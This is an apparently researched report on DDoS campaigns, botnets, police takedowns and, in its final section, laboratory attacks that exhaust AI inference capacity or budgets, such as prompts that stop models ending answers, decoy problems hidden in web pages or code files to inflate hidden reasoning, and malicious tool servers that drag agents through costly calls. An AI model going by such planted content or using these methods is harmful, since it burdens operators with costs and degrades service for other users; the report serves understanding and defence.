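
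In November 2023 the group advertised a way past Cloudflare's protection and claimed that 10,000 requests per second would then be enough to take down a website. If each request is 1,000 bytes, that is 80 megabits per second, which a fast home connection can carry. If each request also takes a twentieth of a second of processor time, the victim needs 500 processor cores to keep up. On these figures, a small amount of traffic can create a large amount of work, but the request size and processing time are assumptions, and the seller had reason to exaggerate.

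The amount of work depends on the page. A news article is the same for every reader, so a filter can usually return a stored copy. A login, a search or an account page needs fresh work each time, and a chatbot's answer needs far more. The group's alleged targets included a login site for the airline Flydubai, the doctor search at Cedars-Sinai and the interfaces behind Israel's alert apps. CrowdStrike says the group quickly found API endpoints whose failure would make a whole service unusable. It was not always so selective, and also attacked news sites' home pages and an FBI contact page.

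### How skilled the group was

CrowdStrike finds it remarkable that two people with fairly little time and money could disrupt major online services. It attributes their success to custom-built infrastructure, sophisticated ways around DDoS filters and their choice of targets. The indictment describes a somewhat larger but still very small group of at least five members.

In an alleged private message from April 2023, Ahmed Omer wrote that he couldn't take Google down with "l4", meaning a Layer 4 attack, which floods a target's network with traffic. This alone is weak evidence about his skill, because Google has enormous network capacity and very few attackers could overwhelm it.

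He had trouble with smaller targets. In May 2023 he asked how to take down the Red Alert website. He also obtained an address for a server behind another Israeli alert site, attacked it, and reported that the site stayed up. On July 1 he discussed ways to attack the French telecom company Orange and eventually said he could take down its Tunisian website. The group began attacking Riot Games on July 2, and on July 5 he asked another Telegram user for help against one of the company's websites.

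The earlier messages predate the Microsoft campaign, so the group may have improved. By March 2024 it was attacking telecom companies, and Peterson writes that services like this one generate more traffic than smaller internet providers can withstand. Prosecutors say the attack on Zain also disrupted a US Defense Department network in Bahrain. But the July requests for help came a month after the attacks on Microsoft, which suggests that the group could not easily repeat its success against other large companies.

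There is little evidence that the group could break into systems. It claimed to have stolen data, but the only successful intrusion among the 145 overt acts is the defacement of a local government website in Nyeri, Kenya.

The group seems to have been good at running an attack service and finding weak points, using mostly well-known methods. Amazon calls the attacks "conventional" and says it was somewhat surprised that they disrupted "a large cloud provider". Amazon doesn't name the provider, but it probably means Microsoft, a direct competitor, so Amazon's surprise deserves some caution.

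### What the service cost

The group's adverts, as Peterson and prosecutors quote them, show a range of prices:

| Date of advert | Offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 and 19, 2023 | Access for a day, a week or a month | $100, $600 or $1,700 |
| November 12, 2023 | A way past Cloudflare's protection | $5,000 |
| February 21, 2024 | One day, up to 100 attacks, higher claimed power | $300 |
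| February 21, 2024 | Three weeks' access to a more powerful tool | $3,000 |
| March 2, 2024 | Shutting down internet providers in chosen countries | $500 an hour |
| March 5 and 6, 2024 | One day, up to 100 attacks | $150 |

A customer who used all 100 attacks on the $150 plan paid $1.50 for each. Someone who wanted to attack one website once had to pay for the whole day, although the March 6 advert offered a test for $30. The monthly plan worked out at about $57 a day. Krebs on Security lists the weekly price as $700 rather than $600, perhaps from another advert. Buyers could also negotiate.

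The claims about the tool's power are harder to believe. One advert offered up to 2.4 terabytes per second, which literally means more than 19 terabits per second (Tbps). The seller probably meant terabits, but even that figure lacks support. The FBI tested the tool, but neither the FBI nor prosecutors published a measurement of how much traffic it could send.

### Volunteers with their own computers

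NoName057(16) gets much of its attack traffic from supporters who install its DDoSia program. The program fetches a list of targets from the organisers' server and sends requests to them from the volunteer's computer. The organisers don't need to hijack those machines, but they must keep recruiting volunteers.

An individual volunteer may contribute very little. The Moscow Times' example of crypto rewards involves 500,000 requests a day, or fewer than six per second. At that steady rate, it would take about 1,700 volunteers to produce the 10,000 requests per second that Anonymous Sudan advertised. Volunteers could send more in short bursts, and targeting well-chosen pages would increase the effect. Even so, these numbers are consistent with ENISA's finding that the group's attacks caused almost no confirmed outages.

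### KimWolf and other hijacked devices

Hijacked devices can provide far more traffic. KimWolf is a botnet based on Mirai, a program whose source code became public in 2016. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2026) cites private-sector reports that KimWolf infected millions of devices and launched attacks of more than 30 Tbps in late 2025.

Peterson puts this at roughly three times the previous record. But *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) had already described a 29.7 Tbps attack by Aisuru, a related botnet, so Peterson seems to be comparing it with an older record. The Justice Department's figure for KimWolf is "nearly 30" Tbps, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives a peak of 31.4 Tbps and treats the two botnets as one,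 Aisuru-Kimwolf. The botnets share code, which may explain why the sources divide the attacks between them differently.

Estimates of KimWolf's size also vary. Researchers who took over one of its control domains saw about 2.7 million internet addresses contact the domain in three days, and estimated that KimWolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices (Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). Counting addresses gives only a rough idea of the number of devices because a home's address can change and several devices can share one.

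A private message that Peterson attributes to Jacob Butler, the alleged operator of the KimWolf botnet, supports a similar figure. According to the message, 28% of the pool, or over 700,000 addresses, was in the United States, which implies a total of about 2.5 million. A draft email, also attributed to Butler, claimed 36.6 million, but it reads like a taunt aimed at Peterson. Butler has denied any involvement in the botnet.

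CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* describes the combined botnet as mostly Android-based smart televisions. Spread over 1.8 million devices, 31.4 Tbps comes to only about 17 megabits per second each. An attacker would need more than 3,000 rented servers with 10-gigabit-per-second connections to match the total.

Attack traffic can do damage before it reaches the target. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) reports more than 1 Tbps of attack traffic leaving the networks of internet providers whose customers own the infected devices. According to Yoachimik and Pacheco, traffic from the Aisuru botnet disrupted some American providers that were not targets.

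KimWolf was used mainly as a proxy network to relay other people's traffic, but it also launched DDoS attacks. In a January 2026 message, the alleged operator considered removing the DDoS functions because every attack made the proxies work badly. Peterson explains that attacks strain the infected devices until they stop responding.

Hacktivists can rent such a botnet instead of building one. An alleged accomplice told Peterson that Butler sold access to KimWolf, and Yoachimik and Pacheco put the price of renting part of Aisuru at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Anonymous Sudan charged close to that for a much weaker network-layer tool. But a more powerful flood would help less against a well-protected chatbot than against a small internet provider, because a large filtering company can absorb many floods that would cut off the provider.

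### Attack sizes in 2026

Very large attacks are rare. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) blocked 23.2 million network-layer attacks, of which 935 exceeded 1 terabit per second. Nearly 97% stayed below 500 megabits per second. Small attacks can still be serious. Cloudflare estimates that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a single server or website, and that 100 gigabits per second would knock most unprotected data centres offline.

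Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. Attacks above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251, or about one in 72,000. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets may explain the fall. Layer 7 traffic did not grow as the number of network-layer attacks did. Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion web requests as part of DDoS attacks, close to the quarterly average of 14.8 trillion in the first half of the year.

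Hacktivists probably account for only a small part of these totals. In the 72 hours after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, researchers recorded 149 claimed hacktivist DDoS attacks. Cloudflare blocked an average of about 128,000 network-layer attacks per day in that half-year. One claim may cover many short attacks, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

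There is much less data on AI companies. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that Layer 7 attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from one month to the next in September 2025. Without the starting level, readers cannot tell whether the services faced a serious threat or a modest rise from almost nothing. Yoachimik and Pacheco mention public concern about AI that month but offer no evidence that it prompted the attacks.

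Cloudflare also listed generative AI services among the heavily targeted customers in the largest attacks of late 2025, after telecom companies and alongside gaming. Neither of its 2026 reports gives a separate figure for AI companies. The earlier figures do not show who ordered the attacks. Extortionists or paying customers of a botnet could have ordered them for reasons unrelated to politics.

Most of these measurements come from companies that sell protection, including Cloudflare and Akamai. Cloudflare follows its figures on short attacks with an argument for automatic, always-on defence, which it sells. Its counts also depend on its own customers and on how it divides a long campaign into separate attacks. Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) describes faster, more precise and cheaper campaigns.

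Government documents provide only a partial check, because Peterson takes KimWolf's peak size from private reports. But several victims Peterson asked about attacks in the botnet's logs confirmed the dates and times, which is good evidence that the attacks happened, but not of their size.

### Defences that fit the attack

Cloudflare says it has 500 Tbps of capacity against network-layer floods, spread over more than 330 cities. A 31.4 Tbps attack is about 6% of that, but traffic concentrated in one region could still use up the capacity there. Filtering has to be automatic because 96% of the network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026 ended within ten minutes, and a company that waits for an engineer to notice the problem before turning on protection will usually be too late. Services can take hours to recover from a flood that lasts less than a minute.

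Defending against Layer 7 attacks requires more judgement. After the June 2023 campaign, Microsoft adjusted its web application firewall, a filter that examines individual requests. It advised customers to recognise known bots, block malicious addresses and limit the rate of suspicious requests. Customers could also send traffic from unexpected regions to a simple fixed page that takes almost no computing resources to serve.

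Attackers can get around most of these measures. They can use thousands of proxies to keep each address below a rate limit, and local proxies to avoid a regional block. Residential addresses are especially awkward to block because real customers use them too. In the KimWolf messages, the alleged operator joked that platforms "can't ban USA". Regional blocks would also shut out many real users of a chatbot that has users in almost every country.

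Shared information helps defenders because attackers reuse machines. Yoachimik and Pacheco found that botnets already known to Cloudflare sent nearly 70% of Layer 7 attacks in the third quarter of 2025. About 20% involved fake browsers or other suspicious features. The remainder included attacks on login pages and attempts to bypass caches, which resemble Anonymous Sudan's methods more closely. Open proxies are also easier to list than infected televisions, because defenders can search for them much as attackers do.

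A company can also limit how much work strangers can make its servers do. It can serve stored copies where possible, drop idle connections, and require a login before starting an expensive task. The login page then needs its own protection. For an AI service, per-account limits are more useful than per-IP-address limits, because an attacker with thousands of proxies would also need thousands of accounts to get around them.

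Hosting companies and internet providers can stop some attacks at their source. Amazon says it asked more than 2,500 hosting companies and domain registrars to take down over 80,000 hosts and domains in the year to October 2024. Cloudflare gives more than 800 networks a free list of the addresses on their systems that are sending attacks. Stopping attacks at their source works best against rented servers. If the source is an infected television, the internet provider has to either persuade the owner to fix it or disconnect a paying customer.

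## Effects of arrests and takedowns on attack services

Police can also stop attacks by seizing an attack service's equipment or arresting the people who run it, but the results vary widely. Anonymous Sudan went silent after the FBI seized its tool in March 2024, while NoName057(16) resumed its attacks within days of a much larger police operation in July 2025. Most of the careful research is about DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters, rather than either of these groups. Booter customers seem to be mostly gamers attacking each other.

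### How researchers measure a takedown

Researchers estimate how many attacks would have happened without a takedown and compare that with the actual number. They count attacks in several ways, but each method misses some.

Decoy servers record "reflection" attacks, a common booter method. The booter sends small requests to misconfigured machines with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the machines send much larger replies to the victim. A decoy imitates one of these machines and logs the victim's address without flooding the victim. It can't identify the attacker, and it misses floods that don't use reflection, including Layer 7 attacks.

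Booters also publish running totals of their attacks to attract customers. Operators can inflate these figures, and a few clearly have, including one that started its counter at 150,000. Visits to a booter's website are another measure, but they show only that people are looking for the service.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of a takedown with long-term growth and school holidays. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, try to separate them with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than simple chance would produce. In simplified form:

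log(expected attacks per week) = baseline + trend + effect of the month + effect of the takedown

The last term applies only during the weeks when the takedown seems to have had an effect. Collier's team estimated it at −0.393 for an FBI operation in December 2018, which means attacks were about 32% below the expected level (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675).

The method leaves researchers a lot of freedom in choosing events and dates. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, then matched them to events in the news. Arrests and sentencings were frequent, so some matches could be coincidences. Vu and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from known takedowns, but they also tried different start and end dates to find the best fit. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published significance tests suggest.

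### Police action from 2016 to 2018

Collier and colleagues found five significant falls in reflection attacks between June 2016 and April 2019:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
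| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI takedown of several booters, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The two longest falls followed events that affected many services at once. One followed the closure of the section of HackForums, a large hacking forum, where booters found customers. The forum's owner closed it after a phone call with an FBI agent. The other followed the FBI's arrest of three operators and seizure of 15 web domains in December 2018, which took seven working booters offline.

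Removing Webstresser, then the biggest booter, had a shorter effect and also seems to have provoked reprisals. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, while attacks on most of the other countries studied fell.

The largest drop followed the Mirai sentencing, but other events may have disrupted booters at the same time, and the effect varied greatly by country. Collier's team concluded that court cases had no consistent effect.

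Some customers moved to other services. Three large booters led the market until December 2018, when the FBI closed two of them, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market as it recovered. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which studied the same takedown using traffic data from internet providers and exchange points, found a smaller reduction in attacks. Collier and colleagues suggest that this was because the study covered only a few months and so could not adjust for seasonal changes.

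From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in attacks on British targets resumed within months of the campaign's end. Comparing the two countries rules out causes that affected both equally, but something else in Britain could have stopped the growth. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

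### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. It seized 13 more on May 5, 2023. Both seizures were part of a long-running international campaign, best known as Operation PowerOFF. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose targets, hosted the warning page shown on the seized sites, so they could count people trying to visit them.

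Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Many changed only the ending of their web address. But the reopened sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. All 11 booters the FBI seized in May returned, usually within two days.

The table shows weekly attacks before and after the first takedown. The last column gives the study's model estimates, converted to percentages as in the 2018 example.

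| Source of the count | Before | After | Modelled fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT alerts, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Reflection attacks exploit the UDP protocol. The booters' totals are much larger than the other counts, so they are better evidence of whether attacks rose or fell than of how many there were.

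The fall lasted at most about six weeks, and the May takedown had no clear effect on any of the counts. Vu and colleagues write that attacks recovered about as quickly in 2018, but the earlier study they cite estimated that the 2018 effect lasted ten weeks or more. Either way, the larger operation does not seem to have had a longer effect.

Part of the fall may have been seasonal. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the same models show falls of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in NETSCOUT's UDP data, similar to those a year later. The other two sources show no significant fall that Christmas, which makes it more likely that the takedown had some effect. Vu's team treats the measured fall as an upper limit on that effect. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024), which compares industry and academic records, reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that takedowns left an "indeterminate footprint"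 on reflection attacks.

NETSCOUT also counted attacks over TCP, the protocol that most Layer 7 attacks use. These fell from about 300,000 a week to 240,000, but in the model the takedown accounts for a fall of only about 1%, which is not statistically significant. Attacks like those on ChatGPT may therefore have been largely unaffected.

The market recovered partly because the two largest booters, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both takedowns. New, smaller services also appeared. About a quarter of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized booter tried at least one other, so many customers already knew where else to go. Some didn't notice the takedown, and one customer's software kept ordering three-hour attacks from a seized service months later.

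The campaign did change how people talked about booters. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest and fewer claims that booters were legal than five years earlier. The NCA had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The fake sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months but gave customers a reason to distrust other new services.

In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users. The attack data in Vu's study end in June 2023, so they cannot show whether this worked any better.

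### Anonymous Sudan after March 2024

The FBI's seizure of Anonymous Sudan's tool was also part of Operation PowerOFF, according to The Record. A court warrant covered the servers that launched the attacks and those that relayed commands. Security Affairs' *Two Sudanese nationals indicted for operating the Anonymous Sudan group* reports that the FBI also took accounts that held the tool's source code. This would have made the tool harder to rebuild, unless someone had another copy.

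The group had been busy until then. Peterson was watching three of its Telegram channels, and the most active often carried several posts a day. On March 15 the group claimed an attack on the US Department of Justice, and many of the department's users told Peterson that its systems had slowed that day. On March 20, the day Peterson interviewed the brothers, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Threat Alert Notification* (2024) recorded a Telegram post claiming an attack on Emirati government domains. The alert supports Peterson's account of a post about the Emirates that day but does not confirm any damage.

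CrowdStrike reported in October 2024 that the group had been inactive since March. Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024) also says the group's operations ran until March, but dates the claimed attack on the Bahraini telecom company Zain to May. That date must be wrong, because Peterson had already quoted the post claiming it in the affidavit of March 20.

Allied groups, including the Bangladeshi group Sylhet Gang, posted defiant messages after prosecutors announced the charges in October, according to CybelAngel's *Anonymous Sudan's Post Arrest Cyber Chaos*. The messages show that other hacktivists were angry, but they aren't evidence that Anonymous Sudan had resumed its attacks.

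There appears to be no published count of the group's attacks after the seizure. The studies' methods would not have helped much in producing one. The tool's 35,000 attacks in a year average about 670 a week, which is 1.5% of the weekly number that the Hopscotch decoys alone recorded before the December 2022 takedown. Most of the group's attacks also did not use reflection, so the decoys would have missed them.

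The group's silence is still good evidence that it stopped attacking, because it had publicised its earlier attacks so eagerly. It is weaker evidence that there were fewer attacks overall, because the tool's paying customers could have gone to a competitor. The effects of the seizure and the arrests are also impossible to separate, since both happened in March 2024.

### NoName057(16) after Operation Eastwood

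Operation Eastwood ran from July 14 to 17, 2025. Help Net Security's *Global crackdown hits pro-Russian cybercrime, 100+ systems taken down worldwide* reports 24 house searches, seven arrest warrants and more than 100 disrupted servers. It reports two arrests, while The Moscow Times reports three. Police also messaged over 1,000 supporters to warn them they could be prosecuted.

Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) announced success too early. The group had attacked an average of 50 targets a day in the year before the operation, according to Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia*. New control servers appeared on the day the operation ended, and attacks had resumed by July 23, according to Clowser's presentation for the same firm.

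The news outlet Vot Tak and the digital-rights group RKS.Global counted the group's attack commands over a longer period. The Moscow Times reports 56,231 in the eight months before the operation and 61,666 in the eight months after, a rise of about 10%. It also gives monthly averages of 6,300 and 7,708, a rise of 22%, but 56,231 commands over eight months is about 7,000 a month, so the 10% rise is more likely to be right. Neither percentage is adjusted for existing trends, seasonal variation or political events, so the operation may still have prevented some attacks.

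Commands also do not measure how much traffic volunteers sent. The group lost its main Telegram channel, which had 45,000 subscribers, and its replacement had 14,000 by December 2025, according to Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks*. If the number of active volunteers fell in proportion, each command would have produced much less traffic. But that number may have fallen less, because many subscribers probably only read the posts, and the most committed volunteers were the most likely to follow the group to a new channel.

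The operation may also have changed the targets. Imperva's *Operation Eastwood* found that almost half of the attacks it examined were against German websites, including police websites. Germany had issued six of the seven arrest warrants, so these attacks look like retaliation, as did the earlier rise in attacks on the Netherlands. Imperva compared the 20 days before the operation with a similar period starting on July 24. This comparison leaves out the days when the group was offline, so it measures the group's recovery rather than the operation's full effect.

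### RapperBot and KimWolf

In August 2025, prosecutors charged an alleged operator of the RapperBot botnet. The Anonymous Sudan charges also targeted an alleged operator, and Peterson led both investigations. The charges alone do not show how many attacks the RapperBot case prevented, because customers could have switched to other botnets, several of which were still available for hire that autumn.

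In March 2026 American authorities seized domains and virtual servers behind the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets*, police in Canada and Germany took action against alleged operators at the same time. Canadian police searched the home of Jacob Butler, the alleged KimWolf operator.

By May, security experts had told Peterson that KimWolf was operating again. Its operators now sent commands through Tor, a network that hides the source and destination of traffic, which makes the control servers harder to find and seize. The experts estimated its attacks at a few terabits per second, compared with a peak of over 30 in late 2025. The drop suggests that the botnet had lost much of its power, though comparing ordinary attacks with a record one may overstate the loss. Attacks of that size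 would still overwhelm most networks.

Cloudflare suggested that police action might explain why attacks above 1 Tbps fell between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the seizure happened in late March, before the second quarter began. The May criminal complaint against Butler fits the timing better, though other changes in the botnet market could also explain the fall.

### Operators, volunteers and customers

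Anonymous Sudan was unusually vulnerable to arrests because it depended on very few people. Peterson concluded that Ahmed Omer and one accomplice mainly ran the group and its tool. After the authorities detained Omer and his brother and seized the servers and code, few people were left who could start again.

NoName057(16) can replace servers that police seize, and its volunteers keep their own computers. Censys found that the group's control servers often stay online for less than a day even without police action. The group has organisers, although Europol's *Organised crime online* describes its supporters as having no formal leadership, and police put five Russian citizens on Europe's most-wanted list. But police have little chance of arresting anyone who stays in Russia.

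Another reason the booter market can survive the loss of almost any single operator is that its customers can move to a competitor. Collier (2021) found that arresting and sentencing key figures had little lasting effect on the number of attacks. This finding is compatible with Anonymous Sudan's silence, since an arrest can end one service without reducing demand for attacks.

Even a small team can be hard to stop. KimWolf also allegedly had only a few operators, yet it returned within two months. The difference may be that the Omer brothers were in custody, while Butler seems to have remained free after the March search. Devices also stay infected after a seizure. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders had cut them off from its operators. There are too few cases to tell whether custody, the type of equipment or luck mattered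 most.

Booter studies are a poor guide to how political attackers respond to police. The decoys used in these studies record who was attacked but not why, and most of the victims were home internet users. Committed hacktivists might also take more care than booter customers to hide their identities. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, and none came through Tor.

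Warnings may work on teenagers who think booters are legal, but they are less likely to surprise hacktivists who already expect to break the law. Police action can even give hacktivists a new grievance, as the attacks on German websites suggest. But Vu and colleagues point out that volunteers who join during a war often lose interest on their own. If police act just as that happens, a before-and-after count could make them appear responsible for a decline that had already begun.

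## Experiments on exhausting AI inference capacity and budgets

Police action makes it harder for attackers to keep their equipment, but they may need less of it if each request takes a lot of computation to answer. Researchers have spent several years designing requests that keep an AI model running for as long as possible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Anonymous Sudan's traffic reached the company's models in 2023, so most of the public evidence on what such requests could do comes from laboratory experiments.

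### Why some requests cost more than others

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides answering a question into two stages. The model first reads the whole prompt in one pass, which takes more computation for a longer prompt. It then writes the answer, running a full calculation for each token, so the computation in this stage grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

Reasoning models also generate tokens to work through a problem before answering. The user may never see these tokens, but providers charge for them as output, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models can use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task.

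Long answers take up memory as well as computing time. A server stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in an area of GPU memory called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. When the cache is full, the server must delay new requests or interrupt some already in progress.

Agents multiply these costs. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often by calling outside tools such as a search engine. The software usually sends earlier tool results back to the model at every step, and the provider charges for them each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a simple formula for the total:

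total input tokens = N × P + (N × (N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

Here N is the number of calls to the model, P is the length of the starting prompt and T is the length of each tool result. If P and T are both 1,000 tokens, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens and fifty calls use about 1.3 million, 23 times as many. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the bill, but they don't change how the number of tokens grows.

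### Who pays for an expensive request

A resource-exhaustion attack uses computation-heavy requests to take up a service's capacity, so that other users wait or get errors. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's usage bill, and the service may work normally throughout.

At $10 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 500-token answer costs half a cent and a 20,000-token answer costs 20 cents. If an attacker triggered 100,000 of the long answers, the bill would be $20,000, compared with $500 for the same number of short ones. At the $270 per million they give for GPT-5.5 Pro, the long answers would cost $540,000.

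Who pays for an attack depends on how the attacker reaches the model. If the attacker uses the provider's own free or flat-rate chatbot, the provider bears the cost. If the attacker uses a chatbot that another company, such as an airline, has built on the provider's API, that company pays for every token and the provider earns money from the attack. An attacker who opens an API account pays for their own usage, but if they use a stolen key, the key's owner pays.

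The effect on capacity depends on how long each answer takes to generate. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 5 seconds and a 20,000-token answer takes 200 seconds. Ten requests per second would therefore keep about 50 short answers or 2,000 long ones running at once. But an attacker who paid 20 cents for each long answer would spend $7,200 an hour. Anonymous Sudan sold a day's access to its attack tool for between $100 and $300, so hacktivists would probably need someone else to pay for the tokens.

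### Sponge examples and endless answers

Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples" in 2020. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that these inputs exploit large differences in the time and energy a model can use on inputs of the same size. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that energy use and delay rose about 30-fold on language models whose inner workings the researchers could examine, and that a single input to a commercial translation service raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. The longer response time was for the researchers' own request and does not show that other customers had to wait.

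The method was designed for an older type of model, and *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it exploited a component that modern chatbots lack. Newer attacks mostly try to stop the model from producing the token that ends its answer. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), this raised the average reply length of Meta's Llama 2 chat model from 128 tokens to 6,019. The paper notes that a stricter limit on reply length would have been better.

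Dong and colleagues tested their attack, Engorgio, on 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. It made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal. On the Samantha model, for instance, the average total length rose from 314 tokens to 3,952, close to the limit of 4,096. The older sponge examples also worked on some of these models. They brought 78% of Alpaca's responses to the length limit but had almost no effect on Samantha.

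Engorgio requires full access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their main models. The attack also becomes less reliable when the model chooses its words more randomly. On StableLM, 98% of responses reached the length limit at a low randomness setting but only 33% did at a higher one, although an added instruction raised the lower figure to 83%.

Li and colleagues searched for effective prompts using only the length of the model's replies, so they did not need full access. They tested eight models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, and their method worked well on seven. For some models, the search cost only a few cents. But the prompts seldom worked on unrelated models, where most produced fewer than 800 tokens. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model, and possibly after each update.

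### Hidden reasoning

OverThink increases a model's hidden reasoning, which is harder to notice than a reply thousands of words long. Kumar and colleagues placed a difficult but irrelevant problem in material that a model would consult, such as a web page. The model worked on the problem and then usually answered the user's real question as well as before. The user might notice only a delay, but the company running the application would pay for the extra tokens.

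OpenAI's o1 normally used about 570 reasoning tokens per question on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, but used 7,150 under attack, or 13 times as many. On SQuAD, another question set, the attack raised usage from 160 to 7,440 tokens, or 46 times as many. The second ratio is larger mainly because o1 normally needed so little reasoning on SQuAD. In both cases, the extra tokens would cost about 7 cents per question at $10 per million, so an attacker would need to affect many requests to cause a serious loss.

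Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents, hiding the problems in code, documentation and instruction files. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 12.7 times in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, but the detailed results support only 12.7. All the agents' finished code still passed its tests.

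Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but the evidence for a general trend is mixed. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 also used more than the older o3-mini on FreshQA, but on SQuAD it used fewer, 2,940 compared with 4,900. The same number of tokens can still cost more on a model with higher prices.

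### Agents and malicious tools

Limits on the length of one answer protect an agent much less, because an attacker can make it take more steps. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Max Tokens* with malicious versions of tool servers, the outside programs an agent calls to get information or take actions. The servers drew the agent into a long series of wordy calls before giving it the correct result.

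The team tested six models on a simulated agent. Mistral Large's average output rose the most, from 87 tokens per task to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was more than 65-fold. Llama 3.3 averaged 81,830 tokens on one set of tasks, almost five times the limit for a single answer. It still completed 96% of those tasks, compared with 98% normally, so a user who checked only the final result would rarely notice anything wrong.

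Zhang and colleagues measured the cost more directly. They ran 243 sessions across six model families and used providers' listed prices to calculate the cost of 69 attack sessions and nine ordinary ones. The attack sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. The most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents.

The headline figure of 14,293 times compares all the input in a session with the input to its first call, so it includes growth that would occur in any long session and is not a ratio of costs. The most expensive attack session cost about 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary one. Some attacks also ended early. All nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 stopped within two turns.

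These attacks work only if the victim has already connected its agent to a malicious or compromised tool, and the attacker can't control how often the victim uses that tool. At 82 cents a session, a $20,000 loss would take more than 24,000 sessions, so the attacker would need a popular tool, a very busy victim or a lot of time.

Agents can also overspend without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents of agents in real use exceeding their budgets, and describes the problem as common to all major agent frameworks. A surprisingly large bill is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

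### Whether other users have to wait

A long answer harms other users only if it takes up resources they need. When Dong and colleagues ran StableLM on rented cloud servers, a few attackers among the users, such as 5 in 100, greatly increased the time that others spent in the queue and almost stopped the service from completing requests.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan et al., 2026) reports a very different result with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. vLLM uses continuous batching, which lets new requests join as soon as others finish. A long answer occupies one place in the batch, but shorter requests can keep moving through the others. In one test where attackers sent 50–75% of the requests, ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their answers.

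Wang and colleagues then developed an attack that fills the key-value cache, memory that all users share. New requests have to wait, and the server wastes time interrupting and restarting others. The table shows the average wait for the first token, in seconds, on three small open models.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Memory attack, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
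| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

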